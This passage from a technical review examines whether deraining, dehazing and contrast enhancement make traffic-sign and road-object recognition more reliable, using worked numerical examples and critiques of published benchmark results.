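A network trained on such pairs learns to undo the process that drew the streaks. When O = B + S, subtracting S recovers the clean image exactly. But a real streak replaces a little of the background's light, may be out of focus, and passes through the camera's noise reduction and compression together with the scene. The clean half of a synthetic pair also often shows a dry street, so the training data contains few wet roads, reflections or spray. Researchers are still trying to close this gap between synthetic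 and real rain, and *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) aims to synthesise wet surfaces as well as rain.

Scores on synthetic rain are weak evidence of performance in real rain for the same reason. Bahnsen and Moeslund tested several methods on real video from fixed traffic cameras, and measured how well another program could then separate road users from the background. One network, trained on 700 images with artificial rain, improved that program's score by 28.5% on 22 videos from Danish junctions but lowered it by 38.6% on a second set of four snowy videos. Bahnsen and Moeslund were not certain why. The second set had better light and larger objects, so its images may have needed less repair and had more detail for the network to damage.

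Tests on real rain are often much more limited. *DeLiVR* (2025), which presents a network for removing rain from video, reports running a detector on one real rainy image. The detector found one more pedestrian after the rain was removed. *Global Modeling Matters* used 2,496 real rainy driving scenes to compare its network, PW-FNet, with NeRD-Rain. PW-FNet was more than seven times as fast, but a detector's mAP for cars, people and buses was only 0.01 higher on PW-FNet's images than on NeRD-Rain's.

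## Can fog and haze be removed with a physical model?

Fog changes every pixel, but it does so in a regular way, so a program can try to undo the change by calculation. Solving the fog formula for the clear brightness J gives

J = (I − A)/t + A

The earlier sign is 100 m away in fog with an optical range of 200 m, where the transmission t is 0.22 and the airlight A is 200. The white face measures 196 and the black digits 162, and the formula restores them to about 180 and 30. Finding t and A is difficult because the camera records only I.

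### Why one picture is not enough

A hazy colour picture gives three known values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each pixel has four unknowns, which are its three colour values in the clear picture and its transmission. The colour of the airlight adds three more unknowns for the whole picture. A picture of N pixels therefore gives 3N equations for 4N + 3 unknowns.

The formula fits a pixel value of 162 equally well if the surface is black paint (30) seen at a transmission of 0.22, mid-grey (124) at 0.5, or pale grey (162) in clear air.

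Photographers can get more equations by photographing the same view in different weather or through a polarising filter at several angles. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* that a moving vehicle cannot do this. A program with only one picture must assume something about what clear scenes look like.

### The dark channel prior

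The best-known assumption comes from *Single Image Haze Removal Using Dark Channel Prior*, which He, Sun and Tang presented in 2009 and expanded in 2011. They noticed that almost any small patch of a clear outdoor picture, apart from the sky, contains a pixel with a value near zero in at least one colour channel. The pixel may be part of a shadow, a dark surface, or a vivid red object with hardly any green or blue. The dark channel at a pixel is the lowest value of any colour channel in the patch around it. In 5,000 clear pictures, about 75% of the dark-channel values were zero and 90% were below 25.

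Airlight raises these values in fog, so the dark channel gives a rough measure of how much fog lies in front of each patch. The method has five steps:

1. For each pixel, find the lowest value of any channel in a patch of 15 × 15 pixels.
2. Take the 0.1% of pixels with the highest dark-channel values, which are probably the haziest, and use the brightest of them as the airlight A. The brightest pixel in the whole picture would be a riskier choice, because in sunshine it may belong to a white object.
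3. Compute the transmission as t = 1 − 0.95 × (lowest value of I/A in the patch). If the darkest pixel would be black in clear air, all its light is airlight, so its I/A equals 1 − t. The factor 0.95 leaves a little haze on distant objects to keep the picture looking natural.
4. Refine the edges. The patches make the map of transmission blocky, so a technique called soft matting adjusts it to change where the colours of the picture change.
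5. Invert the formula, using 0.1 wherever t is lower than that, because dividing by a number close to zero would magnify the noise enormously.

On the example sign, a patch that includes a digit has a lowest value of 162. Step 3 then gives a transmission of 0.23, compared with the true 0.22, and the inversion restores 145 of the original 150 levels between face and digits. This accuracy is partly luck, because the digits are not perfectly black, which lowers the estimate, and the factor 0.95 happens to raise it by about the same amount.

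The method of He and colleagues took 10 to 20 seconds to process a 600 × 400 pixel image on a desktop computer of the time. Later versions are much faster, and Galshetwar and colleagues list one that runs on high-definition video in real time.

### Why signs cause trouble

White and grey surfaces are close in colour to the airlight, A, so the method can underestimate their transmission. A transmission near zero is right for the sky, which is very far away, but wrong for a nearby white sign. At 25 m in the example fog, the true transmission is 0.69 and the white face measures 186. If a patch contains only white, the program computes a transmission of 0.12 and darkens the face to about 80. A patch that also includes a digit gives about 0.6 and leaves the face at 177, so the same white face ends up in two shades. The edge refinement should even out some of this difference, but it starts from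 a bad estimate.

Fading causes a milder version of the same error. When the red ring has faded and its green and blue values are 88 instead of 30, the program estimates a transmission of 0.17 for a patch with no black in it at 100 m, and exaggerates the contrast.

When a sign is small in the image, most patches on it also cover something next to it, often at another distance. At 100 m, for example, the sign is 20 pixels wide and the patch is 15. Trees 300 m from the camera do little harm to the sign itself, because the fog has made them almost as pale as the airlight and the digits are still the darkest pixels. A dark tree trunk 30 m from the camera does more harm. Its pixel value is about 92, so any patch that touches it gets a transmission of 0.56, and the part of the sign inside that patch regains a contrast of only about 60 levels.

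Changing the patch size does not solve this. He and colleagues found that patches of 3 × 3 pixels produced oversaturated colours, because many contained no dark pixel, while large patches left halos where near and far objects meet. The refinement step can reduce halos, but it relies on visible colour edges, and in the example fog a white sign border differs from the pale background by only about four levels.

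At night, airlight varies across the picture, so no single estimate fits all of it. Suppose the fog has a brightness of 200 under a street lamp but only 60 in front of the sign. A program takes 200 as the airlight for the whole picture. If the darkest value on the sign is 65, the program computes a transmission of 0.69 and raises the contrast by a factor of 1.4, although the headlight beam has lost 95% of its light on the way to a sign 100 m away and back. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods for night-time haze.

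### What inversion does to noise

Dividing by t amplifies every difference from the airlight, including the camera's random noise. On the example sign, inversion raises the difference of 34 grey levels back to 150, but it also raises noise of 2 levels to about 9, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 17.

*PhysDNet* (2026), which presents a dehazing network that also uses LiDAR, derives the general rule that noise with variance σ² has variance σ²/t² after inversion. The paper tests this rule by adding fog and noise of known strength to 300 frames. The squared error followed the rule over two orders of magnitude, with a correlation of 0.98. Since both the fog and the noise were artificial, the test mainly confirms the algebra.

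Inverting the model with the correct t and A therefore adds no information about the sign. If contrast relative to noise determines the reading distance, as assumed in the earlier estimate, inversion does not increase that distance.

However, a neural recogniser trained only on clear images can also fail because the contrast is unfamiliar. Its training images rarely included black digits just 34 levels darker than their background, so its filters may respond too weakly to them. Noise alone would hardly hide a digit at a ratio of 17, so the unfamiliar contrast could well be the bigger problem at 100 m, and inversion would help with that. A network that was trained on foggy signs, or that normalises each cropped sign, has less to gain from inversion because it already makes much of this correction itself.

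At 200 m the difference falls to 7.5 levels and the ratio to below 4. Full inversion would raise the noise to 40 levels. Setting a lower limit of 0.1 on t holds the noise to 20 levels but restores only half of the contrast. If the camera's compression has already discarded such faint detail, inversion cannot restore it.

Small errors in the estimates should not make the digits unreadable. If A is 5 levels too high, the whole sign is 17 levels too dark, but the difference between face and digits stays the same. If the error affects only the blue channel, the white face turns yellowish, which could mislead a recogniser that depends on colour. If the transmission is estimated at 0.27 instead of 0.22, the restored difference between face and digits is 124 levels instead of 150, which should still be readable.

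Gamma correction can do more damage. Most cameras brighten darker tones before storing a picture, so the stored values are not proportional to light. Suppose the sign still measures 180 and 30 in clear air, but the camera applies a typical gamma of 2.2. The same fog then reduces the difference to 17 levels at 100 m, and inverting the fog model on the pixel values restores only 77 of the original 150 levels, even with the correct transmission. Converting pixel values back to light first avoids this error but requires the camera's response curve. Ding and colleagues measured their camera's curve in a laboratory at 20 levels of brightness and found that skipping the conversion biases the estimate of fog density.

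### Networks that estimate the fog or skip it

Learned dehazers differ in how much of the formula they use. DehazeNet, an early example, predicts the transmission and then inverts the formula to recover the clear picture. AOD-Net combines transmission and airlight into one quantity and computes the clear picture from it. FFA-Net, DehazeFormer and DEA-Net drop the formula and learn to turn a hazy picture directly into a clear one.

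In principle, a network can learn that a white disc with a red ring is a sign and not fog, without having to find a dark pixel. But it learns from pairs of hazy and clear pictures, and the haze in most pairs is synthetic. Galshetwar and colleagues warn that such training limits how well dehazers work on real haze.

*PhysDNet* uses the formula only during training. One branch of the network outputs the clear picture directly. A second branch predicts t and A and puts them through the inversion, and the errors of both branches adjust the weights that they share. The slope of the inverted picture with respect to t is

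∂J/∂t = (A − I)/t²

The factor 1/t² is about 20 at a transmission of 0.22 and 400 at 0.05, so training concentrates on the foggiest parts of the picture. The difference A − I also shrinks in thick fog, so once the estimates are accurate, the slope grows only as 1/t. The vehicle runs only the first branch, which learns to suppress the amplified noise.

Training without the second branch lowered the PSNR on synthetic fog from 35.6 to 30.0 dB. The benefit seems to depend on giving the network the true transmission during training. On ordinary colour pictures that lacked this data, the versions with and without the branch scored within 0.15 dB of each other.

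Diffusion networks are also used for dehazing. *Hihaze* (2026) adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce a clear picture in one step instead of many. Slowness has been a serious obstacle for such networks. *PhysDNet* estimates that two earlier diffusion dehazers would need about 3 and 17 seconds per picture on a small embedded computer. A single step should remove much of that delay, but the network could still generate a digit that isn't on the real sign.

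The medium-sized version of *PhysDNet* processes 45 pictures of 256 × 256 pixels a second on a chip that uses less than 4 watts. If processing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the rate would drop to about 1.4 a second for 1920 × 1080 frames. Dehazing only the parts of the frame where a sign is likely would be more practical.

### Getting distance from LiDAR or stereo cameras

With the distance d to each point, a vehicle can calculate the transmission as t = exp(−βd). It then only has to estimate the scattering coefficient β and the airlight, which are roughly the same across the scene, instead of a separate transmission for every pixel.

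LiDAR measures distance directly, but its readings are sparse, covering only about 3% of the pixels in the data that *PhysDNet* uses. Signs suit LiDAR well because their sheeting returns laser light strongly and one good reading gives the distance of the whole flat face. Fog also weakens and scatters the laser pulses, as *FogDrive* notes, so the readings are less dependable in fog, when the vehicle needs them most.

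For a sign, an error in β matters more than an error in distance. In the example fog, misjudging the distance by 5 m at 100 m changes the restored contrast by about 8%, while setting β 20% too high makes the restored contrast 35% too high.

A vehicle can estimate β by watching the same object at several distances. The digits of the example sign measure 162 at 100 m and 120 at 50 m. With an airlight of 200, the gap between digits and airlight grows from 38 to 80 levels as the vehicle covers the 50 m, which gives

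β = ln(80/38)/50 = 0.015 per metre

If the program instead estimates the airlight as 210, the same measurements give a β of 0.0126, which is 16% too low. Older methods estimated the airlight first and then used it to calculate β, so any error in the airlight caused an error in β.

Ding and colleagues estimate β and the airlight together. Their program uses a pair of cameras to track landmarks around the vehicle and measure the distance to each. Every landmark has its own unknown clear brightness, but β and the airlight are common to all of them, so a hundred landmarks seen in ten frames each would supply 1,000 measurements for 102 unknowns. The program looks for the curves that best fit the measurements. It updates them whenever the vehicle has moved at least 5 m, so the fog needs to be uniform only near the vehicle.

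This approach depends on good landmarks. It estimated the airlight poorly on country roads with few distinct features and in traffic where the surrounding vehicles moved at a similar speed. It also works only in daytime.

Other researchers let a network estimate the distance. *Progressive Depth Learning for Single Image Dehazing* (2021) reports that estimating depth together with transmission improved dehazing of street scenes, especially in distant, thick haze. In *Depth-Centric Dehazing and Depth-Estimation from Real-World Hazy Driving Video*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a depth network's distances both to fill in the fog formula and to check that each point keeps the same brightness from one dehazed frame to the next. This approach needs no extra sensor, but the depth network must work from a foggy picture.

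### Results on synthetic fog

*PhysDNet* compares several methods on 1,299 clear frames with synthetic fog added. The frames come from Seeing Through Fog, a collection of driving scenes recorded in northern and central Europe. The table shows results for images of 256 × 256 pixels.

| Method | PSNR | Typical error in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dark channel prior | 17.6 dB | 33.5 |
| AOD-Net | 20.7 dB | 23.5 |
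| DehazeFormer-T | 32.2 dB | 6.2 |
| DEA-Net | 33.7 dB | 5.3 |
| FFA-Net | 33.8 dB | 5.2 |
| LiDAR-assisted network, large version | 36.5 dB | 3.8 |

The comparison puts the dark channel prior at a disadvantage because the frames come from a monochrome near-infrared camera. Without colour channels, the method has to rely on shadows or black surfaces.

The test also favors the LiDAR-assisted network, because the program that added the fog calculated its density from the same LiDAR readings that the network receives as input, and the LiDAR had recorded them without that fog. When all LiDAR readings were removed, the large version fell to 30.6 dB, below FFA-Net, which uses only images. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network had learned to use the LiDAR input.

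Simply adding LiDAR to the other networks did not reliably help. On larger images, it raised FFA-Net's score by 0.9 dB but lowered DehazeFormer-T's by 3.5 dB.

All these networks also perform worse in fog denser than their training fog, which had optical ranges of about 75 to 600 m. In a test with about 30 images per density, the medium version of the LiDAR-assisted network scored 32 dB near the dense end of the training range, but 26 dB at 50 m and 16 dB at 30 m.

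Ding and colleagues tested their estimates of β on three sets of computer-generated driving scenes with optical ranges of 30 to 80 m. Their typical error was 9% to 21%, depending on the set. An older sequential method had errors of 66% to 84%, which fell to 17% to 28% after Ding's team improved it.

### Results on real haze and real fog

Pictures of real haze paired with a clear picture of the same scene are scarce, and most do not show fog on a road. According to *RTE-FM-Dehazer* (2026), the I-HAZE collection comes from an indoor fog chamber, another uses dense glycol fog in suburban scenes, and a third uses smoke generators. The test sets are also small. *Backbone-Agnostic Stochastic Perturbation Learning for End-to-End Real-World Image Dehazing* (2026) tests on 5 pairs from I-HAZE, 10 from the outdoor collection O-HAZE and 15 from NH-HAZE, which has patchy haze. Only LMHaze, with 1,115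 test pairs, is much larger.

*PhysDNet* applied the networks from its synthetic test to two of these collections without retraining them or supplying LiDAR. The scores below are for brightness only:

| Network | O-HAZE | NH-HAZE |
|---|---|---|
| AOD-Net | 15.1 dB | 12.2 dB |
| FFA-Net | 19.2 dB | 14.5 dB |
| DehazeFormer-T | 19.5 dB | 14.6 dB |
| DEA-Net | 19.9 dB | 14.6 dB |
| LiDAR-assisted network, medium version | 20.5 dB | 14.7 dB |

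A score of 20.5 dB means a typical error of 24 grey levels, and 14.7 dB means 47, so the errors are several times as large as on synthetic fog. The change from infrared to colour cameras probably explains part of the loss. Except for AOD-Net, the networks' scores differ by little more than 1 dB on O-HAZE and hardly at all on NH-HAZE, so their ranking on synthetic fog is little help in predicting which would be best in patchy haze.

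Scores on NH-HAZE depend heavily on the test procedure. *PRISM* (2026) reports 18.5 dB for FFA-Net on this dataset, 4 dB more than in the table, and 20.1 dB for its own method. Different training data may explain the 4 dB difference. Some researchers train on other image pairs from NH-HAZE, so the network learns that particular haze and its score is a poor guide to how it would perform in unfamiliar fog.

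Natural fog on real roads is the most relevant test, but the evidence from it is the most limited. Ding and colleagues recorded more than 40 minutes of driving in fog, about 34,000 frames, and drove the same routes again under overcast skies for comparison. They ran DehazeFormer and another recent network, C2PNet, on sample frames and found the effect "barely visible". They obtained more accurate colours and removed more fog from distant objects by combining their own airlight estimate with the transmission and inversion steps of the dark channel prior. The sky varied in colour, particularly at dawn, which caused errors in methods that estimate the airlight from one picture. They judged these results by eye because nobody can measure the true fog parameters along an open road.

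*PhysDNet* reports that the outputs of its network's two branches agree to 37.5 dB in dense real fog and 33.8 dB in light fog. This agreement does not measure accuracy, because both branches could make the same mistake on a sign. They share most of their weights and are explicitly trained to agree.

Scores that need no clear picture are not a good substitute. One of them, BRISQUE, rates how natural a picture looks (lower is better). On O-HAZE, the untouched hazy pictures scored 7.8, better than the 9.5 scored by the best dehazer in the *PhysDNet* test. According to *FogDrive*, even PSNR and SSIM, which use a clear picture, poorly predict how much a dehazer helps a detector.

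## What can contrast enhancement recover?

Contrast enhancement spreads out an image's brightness or colour values without estimating how much fog or darkness compressed them. It can bring out faint digits that the camera recorded, but it also amplifies the camera's noise.

### Stretching and gamma correction

Linear stretching takes the darkest value a and the brightest value b in an image and spreads everything between them over the full scale:

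I′ = 255·(I − a)/(b − a)

Suppose fog has reduced the grey values in a cropped sign to the range 120 to 154. Stretching that range to 0 to 255 multiplies every difference by 255/34, or 7.5, which turns the digits black and the face white. Noise of 2 levels grows to 15, so the ratio of contrast to noise stays at 17. The picture still contains at most 35 different grey values, now seven or eight levels apart.

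A single bright reflection can set b too high and weaken the stretch, so programs often ignore the most extreme values. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), which tested neural networks on German traffic signs among other images, describes a version that lets 1% of the values saturate at the dark and bright ends.

Gamma correction bends the scale instead:

I′ = 255·(I/255)^γ

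A γ below 1 brightens dark tones and moves them further apart. In a night image where a sign's face measures 40 and its digits 8, a γ of 0.5 raises them to 101 and 45, so the difference grows from 32 levels to 56. In the earlier example of a sign 100 m away in daytime fog, the face measures 196 and the digits 162, and the same correction shrinks the difference from 34 levels to 20. A γ of 2 would raise it to 48. *Investigating Weather-Adaptive Dehazing Effects on YOLOv9 Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (Saptoto, Andono and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.6 to 0.9 as the usual range for brightening dark areas. On its own, any value in that range would make the foggy sign fainter.

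### Why one curve cannot undo fog

If a frame is evenly dim because the exposure was too short, every surface has lost the same share of its light, so a single gain corrects the brightness of both near and distant signs.

Restoring contrast lost to fog requires a different gain at each distance. With an optical range of 200 m, restoring the original difference of 150 levels between a sign's white face and its black digits requires a gain of 2.1 at 50 m, 4.5 at 100 m and 20 at 200 m. In the same fog, the white face of the sign at 50 m measures 191 and the black digits at 200 m measure 192. A curve that depends only on pixel value must give both nearly the same output, although the white face should be 180 and the digits 30.

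Stretching the contrast of a cropped sign avoids this problem, much as normalising each crop does, because transmission is nearly the same across the sign. But the detector must first find the sign in the original, low-contrast image.

### Histogram equalisation and CLAHE

Histogram equalisation gives more of the output scale to the grey levels that occur most often. If h(j) is the number of pixels at level j and N is the total, then

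I′ = 255·(h(0) + h(1) + … + h(I))/N

Two grey levels therefore end up separated by 255 times the share of pixels that lie between them. In a whole 1920 × 1080 frame, a sign 100 m away covers about 400 of two million pixels, so the rest of the scene determines the result. If 30% of the frame's pixels lie between the digits' grey level of 162 and the sign face's 196, the sign's contrast grows from 34 levels to about 77. If only 5% do, it shrinks to about 13 and the sign becomes harder to read.

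*Robust Two-Stream Multi-Feature Network for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2020), which enhances pictures taken inside cars, notes that a single curve works poorly on images with large bright or dark areas. Road scenes with a bright sky often fit that description. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) uses local curves instead:

1. Divide the picture into tiles, often in an 8 × 8 grid.
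2. Count the pixels at each grey level in a tile. Cut any count above a clip limit down to that limit, and share the surplus evenly among all levels.
3. Compute an equalisation curve for each tile.
4. Blend the curves of neighbouring tiles at each pixel, so that no tile borders appear.

Saptoto and colleagues give the clip limit as

C = α·(pixels in the tile)/256

The number of pixels at a grey level sets how steep the curve is there, so the clip limit α restricts how much CLAHE can magnify a difference between levels. Redistributing the clipped pixels can add at most 1 to that gain. With α = 2, the gain is therefore at most about 3, so a difference of 34 levels grows to no more than about 102, and noise of 2 levels to no more than about 6. A low clip limit keeps noise down but also gives up some contrast.

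In a 1920 × 1080 frame, each tile of an 8 × 8 grid measures 240 × 135 pixels. A sign 100 m away fills about 1% of a tile, so the curve applied to it still depends mostly on the trees or sky beside it.

### Retinex and white balance

Retinex methods assume that a pixel's brightness is the lighting multiplied by the surface's reflectance, R. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The program blurs the picture with a broad filter F to estimate the lighting, then subtracts it:

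log R = log I − log(F ∗ I)

Retinex correction suits a sign that is partly in shadow. Suppose the face and digits measure 180 and 30 in sunlight but 60 and 10 in the shade. The face is six times as bright as the digits in both parts, so removing the effect of the lighting makes the two parts match. In fog, airlight adds to the sign's own light instead of multiplying it, which lowers the ratio. At 100 m in the example fog, the face is only 1.2 times as bright as the digits, and Retinex correction leaves that ratio largely unchanged.

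*Traffic sign detection and recognition under low illumination* describes an image-enhancement method for traffic signs. The program picks out dark images, separates lighting from reflectance in their brightness channel, and passes the adjusted images to a detector.

White balance corrects a colour cast. The common grey-world method assumes that the scene averages to grey, and multiplies each channel by whatever makes the three averages equal. If k is the target average, the red channel becomes

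R′ = R·k/(average of R)

where R now stands for a red value. Under a yellowish street lamp, the red, green and blue channels might average 120, 100 and 60. A white face that measures 180, 150 and 90 then becomes 140 in all three channels.

The assumption fails on a close crop of a stop sign, because most of the crop really is red. The method weakens red and strengthens green and blue until the white letters turn cyan. A program should therefore compute the gains from the whole frame.

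### What remains on a faded sign

Contrast stretching can make a worn sign clearer as long as the remaining pigment still differs measurably in brightness from the sign's face. If black digits have faded to level 140 on a face at level 180, stretching the crop multiplies the 40-level difference by 6.4. The digits should then be clear on a nearby sign in good daylight, with noise of 2 levels.

Colour is harder to restore. The faded stop sign in the earlier example had a background with red, green and blue values of 180, 88 and 88. Stretching the green and blue channels so that 88 returns to 30 gives a convincing fresh red, but the program has to assume that the pink was originally that red.

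The assumption becomes riskier as the tint gets weaker. Suppose a red ring has faded to 180 in red, 176 in green and 176 in blue. The four-level difference is barely above the noise, and slightly warm evening light could produce the same values on white paint. Strengthening the tint enough to make the ring red would also redden white paint in that light. Once all three channels are equal, no gain can bring back the hue, and the recogniser has to rely on the sign's shape and digits.

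Stretching also makes damage such as dead spots stand out more.

### Recognition with and without enhancement

*RIECNN* (Abdel-Salam, Mostafa and Abdel-Gawad, 2022) reports 99.75% accuracy on the German benchmark for a network that classifies enhanced images. High scores on this benchmark do not show that enhancement helped, because other networks also exceed 99%. Enhancing and classifying an image together took no more than 1.3 ms, so enhancement can be fast.

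Comparisons with and without enhancement are more informative. *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (Vieira, 2025) classified the German crops by the directions of their edges, using a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes. *Traffic Sign Classification Under Varying Lighting Conditions in the Philippines* (Tomas, Legaspi and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,000 crops of seven types of sign from Metro Manila. *Comparison of Image Preprocessing Techniques for Vehicle License Plate Recognition Using OCR* (2024) tried CLAHE on number plates, a related test because a camera has to read characters on them too.

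| Test | Enhancement | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, edge directions | CLAHE | 89.65% | 90.33% |
| Philippine signs, network pretrained on general images | Zero-DCE | 92.45% | 92.10% |
| Philippine signs, network also pretrained on German signs | Zero-DCE | 96.43% | 98.21% |
| Number plates | CLAHE | 71.7% | 70.75% |

Vieira's gain from CLAHE is doubtful. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but the F1 score fell from 0.879 to 0.874, which suggests that CLAHE helped with common signs and hurt with rarer ones. Accuracy on a held-out part of the training set also fell, from 98.88% to 98.21%. Converting the images to a format that separates brightness from colour did better than CLAHE, with 91.25% accuracy on the test set.

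The CLAHE settings probably didn't suit such small images. Vieira resized the crops to 32 × 32 pixels and used an 8 × 8 grid of tiles. If the program made the tiles after resizing, each one held 16 pixels, too few for a useful histogram. Even the highest clip setting, α = 4, would set the clip limit at a quarter of a pixel per histogram bin.

Zero-DCE, the enhancer in the Philippine test, uses a small neural network to choose a brightness curve for each pixel. With the pixel value V scaled from 0 to 1, one step of the curve is

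V′ = V + aV(1 − V)

where the network chooses a. Repeating the step allows stronger corrections.

If the Philippine test set held a fifth of the images, or about 1,000, the first network got three or four fewer images right with enhancement, and the second got about 18 more. That gain halves the second network's errors, which is encouraging, although Tomas and colleagues give only one test score for each enhanced network. The first network's loss is too small to mean much, and it would become a tiny gain if the network's accuracy without enhancement were 91.99%, as the paper reports elsewhere.

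The scores for individual signs changed more. In the first network, recall for the 60 km/h sign rose from 0.86 to 0.93, while recall for pedestrian crossings fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Tomas and colleagues suggest that enhancement revealed digits hidden in shadow but amplified background texture and false edges.

Tomas and colleagues attribute the first network's overall loss to changes in images that were already well lit. But the paper is inconsistent about whether they enhanced every image or only those with an average brightness below 40. If they enhanced only the dark ones, that explanation cannot be right. They name faded signs as one reason for the work but did not test them separately.

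### Do wavelets help?

A discrete wavelet transform splits an image into four half-size images, one holding the broad pattern and three holding edges in different directions. The simplest version computes the average of each 2 × 2 block of pixels and its left–right, top–bottom and diagonal differences. If both left pixels are 196 and both right pixels are 162, the average is 179, the left–right difference is 34, and the other two differences are zero.

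Airlight, the light that fog scatters toward the camera, changes only the transform's averages if it is even across the image. But fog also shrinks the differences, and the transform does not restore them. A program can reduce noise by setting small differences to zero, but in fog this may also erase the faint edges of digits.

In *A New Hybrid Approach Based on Discrete Wavelet Transform and Deep Learning*, Trabelsi and Nouri (2025) fed all four images from the wavelet transform to a convolutional network and reported 98% precision and 97% recall on German signs. They describe no step that discards small differences, so it is unclear how the transform would remove noise.

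The study does not establish that wavelets helped, because Trabelsi and Nouri do not report results for the same network without wavelets and took rival systems' scores from other papers. Their figures are also inconsistent. Averaged over the 43 types of sign in their table, precision is about 95% and recall about 90%. They show a few blurred and dark examples but give no separate scores for bad weather or faded signs. The program converts every image to greyscale, which discards any colour left on a faded sign.

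### Harm to images that were already clear

Enhancing a clear image can remove useful differences. Suppose a contrast stretch sets every value above 230 to 255. If a pale, faded ring measures 235 in the green channel and the sign face beside it measures 250, both become 255 and the ring disappears from that channel. Equalisation can also amplify noise on a plain wall into texture that a detector wrongly detects as detail.

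A recogniser trained on ordinary images may also do worse on enhanced ones, which differ from its training images. Training on enhanced images should help, but the recogniser can still be less accurate than one that uses the originals. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* reports that, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, networks trained and tested on enhanced images had an average error of 18.93%, compared with 15.91% for networks that used the originals.

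Saptoto and colleagues used CLAHE-based enhancement for rain, snow and sand, and the dark channel prior for fog, to detect vehicles and people in bad weather, with mixed results. Recall rose by 12.3% and precision by 7.1%, but mAP fell by 14.7%, which they attribute to less accurate bounding boxes. However, the AP for bicycles fell by 49.4 points, which accounts for more than half of the drop in mAP, an average over six classes. The test set had only 104 images, so a few bicycles may have had a large influence on this result. They also suggest that false edges are especially harmful to thin structures. If so, false edges would also make the thin strokes of digits on signs harder to recognize.

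One precaution is to enhance only the images that need it, but the rule for choosing them has to detect the specific fault. Selecting images with an average brightness below 40 finds night images but misses daytime fog, which is bright. Vieira's program instead used the spread of grey values, which would detect the low contrast of a foggy crop. It then applied the highest clip limit to the crops with the lowest contrast, which allowed the most noise in them.

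A vehicle could also classify both the original image and an enhanced copy, then combine the results. The 2012 study combined 25 networks, five trained on the original images of German signs and five on each of four enhanced versions. Together they misclassified 0.54% of the test images. The study doesn't report sign-recognition accuracy separately for the five versions, so it is unknown how much the enhanced images contributed.

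## Does restoring the image make recognition more reliable?

Restoration can help a recogniser trained only on clear images. But the largest reported gains come from simulated weather, and results on real haze and rain are much more mixed. In several tests, images that looked better or scored higher for quality were no easier to recognise.

### Why a better-looking image may not help

A restorer that works on single frames computes its output R from the degraded image I and nothing else. Whatever R shows of the sign S must therefore come from I or from the restorer's training. Information theory expresses this limit as

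info(S; R) ≤ info(S; I)

where info(S; I) is the amount that the image reveals about the sign. In principle, a recogniser could do the restorer's calculation in its own first layers, so it would lose nothing by working on the original image. Restorers that also use neighbouring frames or LiDAR can add information, because those are extra measurements.

A restorer trained on images of signs tends to favour the signs that were common in training, so it can restore a rarer sign incorrectly. Suppose an 80 sign is twice as likely as a 50 sign to produce a particular blurred image, but the training images contained four times as many 50 signs as 80 signs. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of 50, a probability of 67%. A restorer that draws the most probable digit will draw a sharp 5, even though the image itself favoured an 8.

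After restoration, the recogniser may give "50" a score of 0.99 even if the digits were unclear in the original image, because the restored image no longer shows that they were unclear. Voting over frames would not correct a misreading if the restorer produced the same wrong digit in every frame. Measurements of how often restorers produce wrong digits on real traffic signs are hard to find.

Restoration can also leave halos, smoothed strokes or exaggerated colours that were absent from the recogniser's training images. *MWFormer* (2024), which presents a restorer for several kinds of weather, reports that a standard YOLOv5 detector found fewer objects with rival restorers than with its own, and misclassified some.

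### What a recogniser trained on clear images can gain

The information limit applies to the best possible recogniser. A recogniser trained only on clear images can fall far short of that limit in fog because the contrast differs from that of its training images, and restoration can reduce this shortfall.

Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, measured this effect on photographs of 257 kinds of object. They added haze at five strengths and tried eight dehazing methods. The table shows the results for AlexNet, a convolutional network, in the thickest haze.

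| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 71.7% |
| Clear | Hazy | 21.7% |
| Clear | Hazy, then dehazed by the best method | 42.5% |
| Hazy | Hazy | 51.9% |

The best dehazer recovered about 42% of the accuracy lost to haze, and training on hazy images recovered 60%. When Pei and colleagues dehazed both the training and the test images, accuracy was about the same as when they dehazed neither. They found the same pattern with two deeper networks and with 4,610 real hazy photographs, 221 of which showed signs.

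In the table, the networks were trained on haze of exactly the same strength as the test haze, which could not be ensured on the road. But Pei and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of all strengths, and dehazing still brought no clear benefit. They concluded that dehazing does not help because it adds no information, though they left open the possibility that better methods might help.

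### Image quality and recognition accuracy

Pei and colleagues then ranked the eight dehazers by PSNR and by classifier accuracy. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.31 to 0.36, depending on haze strength. The correlation between SSIM and accuracy ranged from −0.52 to 0.69.

With only eight methods, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so none of these values shows a reliable link in either direction. Pei and colleagues also used classifiers trained on each dehazer's own output. Such classifiers differ little in accuracy, so chance probably strongly influenced their ranking. Human judgement of the dehazing did not predict accuracy any better. When the team picked out 1,285 well-dehazed images and 1,285 poorly dehazed ones, a classifier was about equally accurate on both groups.

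*Single Image Deraining: A Comprehensive Benchmark Analysis* (Li, Araujo and colleagues, 2019) gives stronger evidence, from images of real rain. It ran five deraining networks on about 2,500 images from cameras in cars and 2,048 from traffic surveillance cameras. Four detectors trained on ordinary photographs were then tested on detecting cars, people and other road users, but not traffic signs. The table gives mAP in per cent.

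| Detector | Car images, untreated | Car images, derained (lowest to highest) | Surveillance images, untreated | Surveillance images, derained (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 16.5 | 15.6–23.4 | 22.7 | 18.0–21.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 27.8 | 23.8–26.7 | 23.3 | 18.7–21.8 |
| SSD | 17.7 | 16.7–17.1 | 8.2 | 7.1–8.3 |
| RetinaNet | 23.9 | 19.3–21.7 | 12.8 | 9.4–10.9 |

Deraining lowered the detection score in 35 of the 40 combinations of detector, deraining network and image set. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks removed meaningful detail along with the rain because they had not been trained to help a detector.

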